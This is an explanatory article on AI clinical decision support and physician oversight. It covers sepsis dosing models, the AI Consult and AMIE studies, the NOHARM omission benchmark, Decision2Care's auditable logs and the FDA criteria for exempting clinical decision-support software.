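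Komorowski and colleagues tried to limit this by excluding transitions that occurred fewer than five times. In a later reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues report that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the patients in the training data had received the recommended combination. They present this as evidence that the AI Clinician avoids rare decisions. But in the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, at most 5% of patients had received the recommended combination.

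### The critics and the reply

The reply was to *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019), which pointed out an odd result in the 2018 paper. In most versions of the model, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors. Jeter and colleagues argued that the scoring method largely ignores patients for whom the AI and the doctors disagree, so bad outcomes in difficult cases may not lower the AI's score.

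Komorowski and colleagues answered that the method can score a no-drug policy only on patients who received no drugs, and these are the healthiest. They said the AI Clinician's score could not be inflated in the same way, because the system recommends vasopressors more often than doctors do. This explains the odd result, but it also confirms that the method can give a dangerous policy a high score by selecting healthy patients. The AI Clinician's greater use of drugs makes this particular error less likely but doesn't rule out subtler ones. The researchers call such evaluation very difficult.

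Jeter and colleagues also objected to the four-hour periods. Within one period, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover after a vasopressor. The average may then look normal, so the software may learn to recommend vasopressors for patients with normal blood pressure. The reply accepts that four hours is "quite coarse" but says that shorter periods would leave too little data in each. It also acknowledges that the first model could have learned some incorrect decisions.

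Jeter and colleagues also disputed the reward. They wanted the software to be rewarded for keeping blood pressure at a safe level, since that is what these treatments do. Komorowski and colleagues replied that trials of different blood pressure targets had found no difference in mortality, and that doctors sometimes harm patients by giving fluid just to improve the readings. Both arguments have some force. A reward for survival reflects what patients care about, but it comes so late that the software can hardly identify which of a dozen doses helped.

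The critics' own experiment was less convincing. They trained a similar model on 5,366 patients, using one-hour periods, and showed one patient for whom it recommended no treatment during several hours of low blood pressure. A single patient is weak evidence, and, as the reply points out, this was a different model. It could not learn from patients who needed neither fluids nor vasopressors, because all the patients it was trained on had received both.

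The two groups agreed that the AI Clinician was not ready for use with patients. Komorowski and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept that is "nowhere near ready" to control doses directly, and say it needs prospective testing before clinical use.

### Penalties for dangerous doses

Some doses are so dangerous that developers need not wait for a trial before discouraging them. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) asked experts to define four hazards and counted how often doctors had caused them in the Boston records. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure (in mmHg), the pressure in the large veins near the heart and a rough guide to how much fluid the circulation contains.

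| Patient | Unsafe treatment | How often doctors gave it to such patients |
|---|---|---|
| Arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 53.7% |
| Arterial pressure above 95 | More than 0.65 µg/kg of vasopressor a minute | 2.5% |
| Arterial pressure of 55 or less, central venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 53.8% |
| Arterial pressure of 75 or more, central venous pressure of 15 or more, over 10 L of accumulated fluid | More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | 37.4% |

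The original AI Clinician chose unsafe treatments less often than the doctors in three of the four situations, with no clear difference in the other (the third row of the table). The researchers then retrained it with a penalty of 30 points for every unsafe decision. Doctors had made such decisions in 2.2% of the periods studied, and the retrained model made them in 1.9%, a relative reduction of 12%.

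Festor and colleagues call these penalties safety constraints, but the model could still choose a hazardous dose if it estimated, perhaps from confounded data, that the dose improved survival enough to outweigh the penalty. If the new model kept the original rewards, survival and death were 200 points apart, so a single 30-point penalty offset a 15-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival. A hard limit would remove the dose from the model's options.

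But judging by the doctors' figures, the definitions seem too broad for hard limits. When doctors leave more than half of a group of patients untreated, some of those doctors probably have good reasons. The researchers mention dying patients whose doctors had decided not to treat their low blood pressure, and patients with a brain haemorrhage who may need unusually high blood pressure. A hard limit would need an exception for such patients.

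The retrained model had an estimated value of 90, compared with 99.5 for the original and 0 for the doctors. On the original scale, 99.5 would mean that almost every patient survives. About one in five patients in the Boston data died within 90 days, so the 99.5 probably reflects the weakness of the evaluation more than the quality of the doses.

### Would doctors catch unsafe advice?

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin as the patient and an experimenter as the nurse. The doctors prescribed fluid and a vasopressor, saw a recommendation that was either safe or unsafe, and could then change their prescription. They rejected 92% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Eye-tracking glasses showed that they looked more at the unsafe recommendations.

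This is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. The doctors had made their own plan first, so they could compare the advice with it. The unsafe advice may also have been fairly obvious. In a similar simulation, reported in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the researchers' ratings of safe and unsafe advice. A dose that is only slightly too high for a particular patient would be much harder to notice, especially at the end of a night shift.

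Doctors in the simulation also rejected safe advice. If they behaved the same way with 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them unsafe, they would follow four unsafe ones and reject about 275 safe ones, so about six in seven rejections would be of safe advice. This need not harm anyone if the doctor's own plan is just as good, but it would make any benefit of the system smaller and harder to detect.

### When to start vasopressin

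When sepsis causes dangerously low blood pressure, doctors usually start with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may add a second one, vasopressin. In a more recent study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (JAMA, 2025), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues used reinforcement learning for a narrower task, deciding when to add vasopressin.

The design avoids some of the AI Clinician's problems. The model makes one yes-or-no decision each hour instead of choosing among 25 combinations every four hours. Its reward combines survival with earlier improvements in measures including blood pressure, lactate and organ function. The researchers trained it on 3,608 patients at five California hospitals and tested it on the records of 10,217 patients at 227 other US hospitals.

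The model would have started vasopressin in 87% of these patients, whereas doctors had started it in 31%. It would have started it earlier, at a median of four hours after the onset of shock instead of five, and when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine. The odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when doctors' decisions had matched the model's (confidence interval 9% to 27%). About 41% of the patients in the test died. If that were the risk without the model, 19% lower odds would reduce it to about 36%.

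That is a large effect, but the comparison has the same basic weakness as the TREWS comparison, because doctors chose which patients received vasopressin and when. Kalimouttou and colleagues adjusted for differences that changed from hour to hour and ran several checks for hidden confounding. But their data did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors controlled it, for instance by draining an abscess. A team that does this quickly may also start vasopressin early.

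Earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis did not find a significant reduction in deaths, according to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*. Those trials did not test this model's timing, so they do not refute it. But a rule that gives the drug to 87% of patients is not very selective, so the trial results are a reason to expect a benefit smaller than 19%. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care doctor quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, warns that the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

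The researchers plan to use the model in real clinical settings before expanding it nationally, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*. The Imperial team had announced a similar plan for the AI Clinician, including trials in UK hospitals (*AI Clinician can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients*). The simulation prospectively tested how doctors respond to advice, but because it used a mannequin, it could not test whether the advice saves lives. As of May 2026, evidence on AI guidance for fluids in sepsis was still mostly retrospective, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*.

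### What the reviewing doctor can check

None of these systems was allowed to treat a patient on its own. Watson advised practising oncologists, while the published evaluations of the AI Clinician and the vasopressin model used past records. The AI Clinician's developers envisaged software that would suggest doses in real time and leave the decision to a doctor.

| System | What a doctor could check | What she could not easily check |
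|---|---|---|
| Watson for Oncology | The patient details, the cited literature and whether the treatment fits the guidelines | Why one treatment ranked above another, and how few cases the ranking came from |
| AI Clinician | Whether the dose is plainly dangerous, and whether the patient's appearance fits the record | Whether this dose gives a better chance of survival than her own |
| Vasopressin model | Blood pressure, lactate, the norepinephrine dose and the source of infection | Whether starting now is better than waiting |

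A doctor at the bedside can catch errors that come from missing information. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives the example of fluid that patients lose through the skin and breath, which the record cannot capture. The software may recommend more fluid to replace it, even though the doctor can see that the patient already has too much fluid.

Errors in what the software learned are much harder to catch. The AI Clinician's developers published an analysis of which variables mattered most to its decisions overall, but they accept that this does not explain the dose it recommends for an individual patient. Experience with the software would not help the doctor much either, because a patient may die after the right dose or survive after the wrong one.

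A hospital could at least show the doctor how many past patients in the same state had received the recommended dose and how many of them had survived. She would then know whether the recommendation was based on five patients or 500, though even 500 would not rule out confounding.

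## Language-model advice under a clinician's review

The AI Clinician proposed a dose, which a doctor could compare with the one she had in mind. A language model's advice can cover a whole consultation, from the questions the clinician asked to the follow-up visit. This advice can be harder to check because the most serious error may be an omission. Developers have tried having the software check the clinician's plan, and having the clinician check a plan that the software drafted.

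### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, provide most of the care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes Penda's tool AI Consult, which checks for mistakes while the clinician works.

The clinician types into the electronic record as usual. Each time she leaves an important field, such as the clinical notes, diagnosis or medicines, the software sends what she has written so far to GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model. The prompt also includes a summary of clinical guidelines, information about Penda's clinics and examples of good responses. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider.

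- Green means no concerns, and a tick appears.
- Yellow means moderate concerns, and a bell appears that the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red means a safety-critical problem, and a pop-up appears that she must acknowledge before continuing.

In one case, a red response from AI Consult led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic. She could have acknowledged the pop-up and kept the prescription, since the clinician makes every decision. AI Consult is therefore A1 (advisory decision support) on Liu and Liu's scale, and its red response is an interruptive alert rather than a hard stop.

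### Fewer errors, but no clear effect on recovery

Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The 57 clinicians with the tool handled 20,589 visits, and the 49 without it handled 18,990. The software also ran for the second group, but its output was hidden from them.

A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which group each came from. The table covers the main study period, from March 1 to April 18, 2025. The error rates are approximate because they are calculated from the published relative reductions and the number of visits needed to avert one error.

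| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) |
| Investigations | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) |

The raters still found a treatment error in about half of the visits with the tool. That figure depends heavily on who did the rating. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed on whether the treatment contained an error only about 61% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The 61% is a rough calculation from the published agreement statistic. Random disagreement tends to make a real difference between groups harder to detect, so it is not a good reason to doubt that the tool helped.

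A better reason for caution is that the raters saw only the written record. By the end of the study, clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 for those without it. If a clinician listened to a patient's chest but did not write it down, the raters would have counted the examination as missing. Some of the improvement in history-taking may therefore be better note-keeping. Note-keeping is a weaker explanation for the results on prescriptions, where the raters also found fewer wrong medicines in the AI group.

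Patients in the AI group did not clearly recover better than the others. When Penda phoned patients eight days after the visit, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the others were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than four in ten patients answered these questions. A trial would need roughly 24,000 answers in each group, about three times as many as Penda had, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.

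Patients' reports may also be a poor guide to the quality of their treatment. Patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted.

Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, two of them about deaths, one in each group. In the comparison group, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate died after the software had silently generated several red responses. In the AI group, an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen died during the first month, when red pop-ups did not always appear. The software had recommended oxygen, but it is unclear whether the clinician saw the recommendation.

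Among 12 reports, Penda found none in which the tool's advice had caused harm, but this is only weak reassurance. If about half of nearly 40,000 visits involved a treatment error, the reports can have covered only a tiny fraction of those errors. Three reports showed errors that the tool had failed to prevent, including a prescription for a drug that was unsafe in early pregnancy.

OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physician raters. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o and might catch more errors, but their warnings would help only if clinicians acted on them.

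### Getting clinicians to act on the warnings

An earlier version of AI Consult gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Penda therefore made the checks automatic, and then had to work out when to run them.

Penda first tried checking the plan when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then she had often explained the next steps to the patient, and taking them back was awkward. Checking after each field solved this but could set off repeated pop-ups. If a red pop-up about an earlier field appeared while a clinician was typing her notes, acknowledging it counted as leaving the notes, so the software checked the unfinished notes and produced another pop-up. Penda's engineers had to stop these acknowledgements from triggering checks.

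Penda also adjusted what counted as red. Missing vital signs stayed red, because a clinician needs them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. Penda made an incomplete history less likely to trigger a pop-up, because meeting the model's standard would have required clinicians to change how they worked too much. It added the green tick late, after clinicians without it had kept waiting in case a warning was coming.

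Even so, the visible warnings made little difference at first. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the last response in at least one category was red. The share began at 35% to 40% in both groups, although only one group could see the warnings. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the clinicians in each clinic, and told clinicians how their rates compared with others'. The share fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the comparison group. Treatment errors were 4% lower in the AI group than in the comparison group in the first month, which could have been chance, and 13% lower in the main period.

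The coaching probably helped, but Penda also made the software faster and more reliable around the same time, so the study cannot separate the two effects. Clinicians also seem to have learned from the tool. The share of visits in which at least one category started red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group and hardly changed in the other group.

Ranking clinicians in this way is risky because a clinician can lower her rate by following wrong advice or writing whatever turns the response green, as well as by correcting a mistake. One clinician complained that the software kept rating injections red even after the clinician had recorded that the patient was vomiting everything. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rated the visits in place of physicians, its ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues accept that clinicians may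 have adapted their records to suit a language model.

The colours were a useful but imperfect guide to treatment errors, which physicians found in 68% of visits whose treatment ended red, 54% of those that ended yellow and 34% of those that ended green. A clinician who trusted every green rating would therefore be wrong in about a third of those visits. For investigations, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour.

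Clinicians with AI Consult also had longer visits, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 minutes for those without it. If the average difference was similar, clinicians spent about 48 extra minutes for each treatment error averted (3.4 minutes × 13.9 visits), although they also averted other kinds of error in that time.

### Guardrailed AMIE

Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) drafts the plan, and the doctor checks it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested a version called guardrailed AMIE, which interviews a patient by text but is not allowed to offer a diagnosis or recommend any test, treatment or lifestyle change for that patient. Before each reply goes out, a second program checks it for such advice and can revise it up to three times.

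After the interview, the software writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. A primary care doctor reads both alongside the full transcript, can edit them, and then either approves the message or arranges a follow-up consultation. The patient receives no diagnosis or plan until the doctor approves it. This resembles A2 on Liu and Liu's scale because the doctor releases a message that is already written. The doctor does not need to be present during the interview, so this is prior review rather than live supervision.

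The researchers tested the system with actors who played patients in 60 invented cases. Twenty early-career primary care doctors and a group of ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants handled the same cases. These clinicians also interviewed the patients by text and had to withhold advice. Another 20 doctors, with more experience, reviewed the notes and messages without knowing who had written them.

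| | Guardrailed AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Correct leading diagnosis (automated scoring) | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Messages approved, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |

Raters found no advice that definitely broke the rule in any of AMIE's interviews. In a typical doubtful case, AMIE suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings.

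These results do not mean that AMIE is a better clinician. The human groups had no training in typed interviews, and doctors normally tell patients what they think as they go along. Vedadi and colleagues, who all work for Google's parent company, warn against reading the comparison as a measure of ordinary practice. AMIE also used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google has since replaced.

Reviewing a case took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a complete text consultation had taken in an earlier AMIE study. The saving could be smaller in a clinic, where consultations are spoken, because doctors probably type more slowly than they talk. The reviewers found the work demanding. AMIE's notes were longer than the clinicians' notes and took slightly longer to review.

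### When editing makes a draft worse

Independent doctors compared the diagnoses before and after the reviewers' edits. For AMIE, the published percentages imply that the edits improved the diagnoses in four of the 60 cases, made them worse in 13 and left them no better or worse in 43. In the human groups, edits tended to improve the diagnoses. The independent doctors also judged that reviewers had not edited AMIE's message appropriately in 43% of cases.

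The difference between AMIE and the human groups is less strange than it looks. Let *q* be the share of drafts that are right, *c* the chance that a reviewer corrects a wrong draft and *s* the chance that she spoils a right one. Review improves the results only if

(1 − *q*)*c* > *qs*.

Suppose a reviewer spoils one in 20 correct drafts. If 63% of the drafts are correct, she needs to fix about 9% of the wrong ones to do more good than harm. If 82% are correct, she needs to fix about 23%. A reviewer with the same skill can therefore improve drafts from a less accurate source but make those from a more accurate source worse overall.

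There are other possible explanations. The reviewers had no training for this task and could not question the patient themselves. They and the independent doctors may also have disagreed about what a good note looks like. Some edits did improve the recommendations for follow-up. According to the researchers' own reading of the cases, reviewers were consistently able to correct details the software had got wrong.

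In one note, AMIE left out a patient's upper right abdominal pain and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. The note would have looked coherent to anyone who hadn't read the transcript. A reviewer could find the missing symptom by reading the transcript, but the more of it she reads, the less time the system saves.

### How often advice leaves something out

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) measured both wrong and missing recommendations in *First, do NOHARM*. The NOHARM benchmark uses 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford. Eight language models proposed possible actions for each case, good and bad, and the researchers merged these into 4,249 options. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each option from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more meant a doctor should recommend the action, and 3 or less meant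 she should not. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it so.

In a revised version with results from 2026, the researchers tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer. The advice contained a potentially severe error in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test. The four clinical tools had the lowest error rates.

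The researchers included some earlier models to show progress over time, so the top of the range may not represent current systems well. Newer models have superseded several of those that generated the options, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They have also superseded GPT-5.4, which the researchers used in a trial with physicians.

Doing nothing carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was safer than no action. This is a low standard, since the primary care doctor who asked the question would have done something.

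Precision is the share of recommended actions that are appropriate, and recall is the share of appropriate actions that the system recommends. If a patient needs eight equally important actions and the advice lists only four of them and nothing else, precision is 100% and recall is 50%. Nearly all the models had lower recall than precision. A doctor can judge precision by checking each recommendation, but to judge recall she has to know which appropriate actions are missing.

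The benchmark probably overstates omissions in some respects. The automated grader often counted an action as missing when the advice implied it without stating it. Many of the missing items concerned counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without a reminder. But the list may leave out actions that none of the eight models proposed, and the benchmark would not count those omissions.

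Omissions also differ from model to model. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from omissions on a scale of 0 to 4. In one of its harm-reduction scenarios, GPT-5.2 scored 4 and five other models scored 1 or 2. Many of these scores are rough because they come from a single response. But a doctor who has learned what one model tends to leave out cannot assume that its replacement will leave out the same things.

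### Good advice that physicians left out

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised trial with 101 physicians in general practice or similar fields. Each physician wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional resources and no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The main score combined precision and recall, with more weight on severe errors.

Physicians scored higher when they had access to AI, but still lower than many of the AI systems working alone. When they used the chat, they exchanged fewer than two messages with the model on average. In the transcripts, GPT-5.4 often suggested appropriate actions that the physician then left out of the plan. If the physicians had added every suggestion the model made to them, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' plans and the model's advice.

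The gap was larger between physicians who actually used AI and those who did not. That comparison is weaker because the physicians chose whether to use it, just as clinicians chose which TREWS alerts to confirm quickly. The scoring may also favour the models, because a busy physician may leave out a sensible item she regards as obvious, and because the list of options came from language models.

The trial measures how much good advice physicians left unused. It cannot show whether they would have followed bad advice, or how often, because the researchers did not plant errors. Doctors in the AI Clinician simulation rejected most of the unsafe doses, but a wrong recommendation is probably easier to miss in a long plan with nine sound ones.

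### Can a reviewer notice what is missing?

A reviewer can notice some omissions, especially of things she considers for every patient. In the AMIE study, reviewers often added a step to escalate care, such as sending the patient to hospital, and improved the follow-up plans. Experienced doctors consider both out of habit. The omission of an unusual test for an unusual disease is harder to notice, because nothing in the advice gives the reviewer a reason to think of it.

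She has a better chance if she makes her own plan before seeing the software's, as in the sequential workflow described earlier. Penda's arrangement does this automatically. Raters found that clinicians with AI Consult less often left out history details, tests, or patient education and follow-up. But writing a full plan first takes longer than approving a draft, so it uses up much of the time AMIE would save.

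A second language model can also check the advice for gaps. In the NOHARM tests, groups of models sometimes produced safer advice than a single model, but only when a strong model made the final review. Models from different companies did better together than models from one company reviewing their own work, probably because models from different companies made different mistakes. But a checker that only adds items will make plans longer, and AMIE's reviewers already spent much of their effort shortening the notes.

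### Decision2Care and a record of the options

Another approach is to show the reviewer which options the software rejected. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Decision2Care, which makes each decision by giving a probability to every option on a predefined list instead of producing free text. A separate program then applies fixed rules to these probabilities. For example, it chooses the most probable next action, and it orders a particular laboratory test if the probability that the patient needs it is at least 50%. The system records the question, the evidence it had at the time, all the probabilities and the rule.

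One patient had pain in the upper right abdomen shortly after surgery to remove the gallbladder. From the history alone, the software put the probability of an inflamed gallbladder at 89%, although the patient no longer had a gallbladder. It put the probability of a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) at 5%, which rose to 45% after a scan of the abdomen and 96% after a scan of the chest. A reviewer can follow these changes step by step, or remove a result and run the case again to see whether the diagnosis depended on it.

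Removing information from a patient's record and measuring the change in accuracy is a stronger test of what a language model relies on than asking it to explain itself, because its explanation may leave out the finding that mattered. When researchers removed two pancreatic enzyme results from the records of patients with pancreatitis, accuracy fell by 54 percentage points. Removing any other source of information made no difference for those patients.

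The researchers tested Decision2Care on the records of 546 emergency admissions at a Boston hospital, each with one of 12 diseases. It diagnosed 86.5% correctly. An agent that worked in text diagnosed 86.1% to 91.7% correctly, depending on which of three language models it used. Decision2Care took about two seconds per case, while the text agent took more than 90.

The software can also hand uncertain cases to a clinician. At a confidence threshold of 0.70, the 546 cases divided as follows.

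| | Correct diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 265 | 4 | 269 |
| Sent for review | 210 | 67 | 277 |

The software therefore kept about half of the cases and diagnosed 98.5% of them correctly. It was also correct in about three in four of the cases it sent for review. A reviewer would need to avoid replacing these correct diagnoses with wrong ones, a mistake AMIE's reviewers sometimes made.

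The researchers also replaced the decisive test results with normal ones. The software then kept only 4.2% of cases, which is the right response to misleading evidence, but it was wrong in about one in six of those.

In each of the four confident errors, the software's confidence had jumped after a single imaging report. When the researchers removed that report, the software got three of the four diagnoses right. In the remaining case, the patient had pancreatitis caused by gallstones, but the software diagnosed an inflamed gallbladder without ever ordering a pancreatic enzyme test. When the researchers added the enzyme result from the patient's record, the diagnosis stayed the same, but the confidence fell to 0.62, low enough that the case would have gone to a clinician.

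Anyone who read the log could see this omission. The researchers read it because they knew the recorded diagnosis and could see that the software was wrong. In a working hospital, a case with a high-confidence diagnosis from the software would not go to a reviewer, so someone would find the missing test only by checking a sample of such cases or after the patient got worse.

A log also lets a doctor see how the software handled a warning. For a patient with appendicitis and a recorded allergy to the antibiotic cefaclor, Decision2Care first chose a drug combination that included ceftriaxone, which is related to cefaclor. Its allergy check flagged ceftriaxone and then a second related drug, and the software settled on a third choice that passed. Doctors are usually right to override allergy alerts, so software that follows every alert may reject a better drug unnecessarily.

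The software's drug choices followed guidelines in 88% of decisions, compared with 81% for the care the hospital documented on the first day. The comparison included only patients the software had diagnosed correctly, so it leaves out treatment after a wrong diagnosis.

The most direct test of whether Decision2Care missed essential records involved predictions of death. The software chose which records to read, while three intensive-care clinicians saw every record available to it. The clinicians first made their own prediction, which took a median of 3.4 minutes, and then did the review, which took a median of 1.2 minutes. The software had read 93% of the records they marked as essential, and in 196 of 216 reviews they found no essential record that it had left unread.

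Bao and colleagues intend clinicians to approve, change or reject the software's proposals, but no clinician has yet used it that way in a published trial of live care. The fixed lists prevent the software from inventing a test, but also from proposing a real test that is missing from them. A reviewer would not see the missing test among the rejected options, so the hospital would need specialists to check the lists.

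## Where the law requires a clinician to decide

Decision2Care's developers chose to leave the final decision to clinicians. The law requires this only in some cases. In the US, software that advises clinicians can avoid regulation as a medical device if it lets them check its reasoning and decide for themselves. The European Union's AI Act will require people to oversee high-risk systems, but not to approve each output. US rules for health insurers go further by requiring a clinician to make or review certain decisions to deny care. State laws also restrict who may prescribe drugs, and Utah has waived some of its rules for pilot programs in AI prescribing.

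### The four US criteria

In December 2016 the US Congress excluded some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets this exemption. The agency issued the guidance on January 29, 2026, to replace a version from January 6. The guidance is not binding, but the four criteria it interprets are law, and software must meet all of them to be exempt:

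1. It does not analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis, a test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional (not a patient) about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

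The first two criteria concern the software's inputs. A scan is an image, but a radiologist's written report on it is medical information. A single blood glucose result is also medical information, while the readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern. The FDA accepts that medical information and patterns lie on a continuum. Vital signs from separate routine visits generally do not form a pattern, but hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings do. Exempt software could therefore become a device if a ward starts measuring patients more often. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) points out that the new wording does little to clarify where a pattern begins.

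The exemption applies to individual software functions, not whole products, so a hospital's record system can contain both an exempt list of asthma treatments and a regulated stroke alarm.

### Lists and single recommendations

Under the third criterion, the FDA accepts a list of options, a ranked list or a list of next steps to consider. For a patient with prediabetes, the software might suggest more frequent visits or a referral to a specialist. For a hospital patient, it might read the daily blood results and suggest several fluids for a drip. The FDA reasons that a list informs the clinician's judgement, while a specific "output or directive" replaces or directs it.

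In practice, a ranked list can differ little from a directive, because a doctor may always pick the first item. A list can also leave out the best treatment. Watson for Oncology sorted treatments into three groups, so it would probably have met this criterion even if its rankings were poor.

The FDA still considers that software fails the criterion if it gives only one recommendation. But since January 2026, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Covington, a law firm, explains that the 2022 guidance seemed to require a list of options even when only one made sense, so developers might have had to add inferior treatments to avoid regulation.

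Under this policy, called enforcement discretion, the software is still legally a device, but the FDA chooses not to enforce the requirements. The agency could reverse that choice without a new act of Congress.

Both law-firm analyses note that the FDA does not explain how to judge whether only one option is appropriate. One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Doctors could often reasonably choose between several antibiotics, so the example seems to apply the condition loosely.

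The software may also have to make this judgement itself, since in another example it can show a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". If Decision2Care had shown only an inflamed gallbladder for the patient who no longer had a gallbladder, the doctor would have seen no alternatives to a diagnosis that could not be right.

### Time to check the reasoning

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose, users, patients and inputs, and describe in plain language how they developed and tested it. It also recommends that the output show relevant facts about the patient and note any missing data.

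Two of the FDA's examples are programs that rank treatments by searching a database of clinical studies. The chemotherapy software is exempt because it gives the doctor the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study and identifies those closest to the patient's case. The depression software is a device because it does not provide the full reports or identify the closest studies. The criterion concerns what the doctor can review, not how accurate the advice is, so the depression software might still produce the better ranking.

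It is less clear how a language model could meet this criterion. According to the Covington analysis, the FDA does not address medical chatbots for clinicians. A model's explanation can omit what determined its answer, so a doctor could review the explanation carefully and still miss the actual basis for the answer.

The FDA does not consider software for a critical, time-sensitive decision to meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of the recommendation. It adds that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. In 2022 the FDA treated urgency as a reason to fail the third criterion. The January 6 version moved most of this reasoning to the fourth, and the January 29 version removed a leftover reference. The reasoning fits better there, since urgency affects whether a doctor can check advice, not whether it is advice.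 However, many of the FDA's examples still cite both criteria, and the agency has not defined which decisions are time-critical.

Several paired examples show which software the FDA would regulate. In each pair, the FDA would not regulate the software on the left, which gives a single output.

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates the software as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
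| Estimates the risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, to help plan care | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends a care pathway for back pain after an injury or in another emergency |

The two cardiovascular programs could use the same inputs. If one gives a long-term risk of 20%, the doctor can repeat the blood pressure measurement, look up the research behind the score and discuss treatment at the next visit. If the other gives a 20% risk for the next 24 hours, she has to decide now whether to send the patient to hospital, which puts her under much more pressure to trust the software.

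The two transplant programs differ in more than the time available for a decision. Before the operation, the patient and a team of clinicians can weigh the first program's estimate against the risks of not operating. During surgery, the second program's prediction is a signal for staff to get help immediately. The second program also uses near real-time measurements, which could make it a device under the first criterion even if the decision were not urgent.

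A long-term risk score leaves a doctor more time to review advice before deciding than a 24-hour prediction does, but its errors may take much longer to discover. She cannot tell from one patient whether a long-term risk of 20% is right, however long she studies the case. Someone would have to follow many patients for years to find out, whereas a hospital could compare 24-hour predictions with what happened by the following day.

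### Sepsis alarms, and what exemption leaves open

Exemption means only that software does not need FDA review as a device, not that it is safe or effective. Exempt functions include drug interaction and allergy warnings, which clinicians override most of the time. A hard stop, which blocks an order, is harder to classify because the FDA's examples are notifications, and blocking an order seems closer to directing the clinician's judgement.

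The exemption also depends on what the developer intends. The software must enable a clinician to review its reasoning, but the four criteria do not require her to do so in each case, so the software could remain exempt even if every doctor in a hospital accepted its first suggestion.

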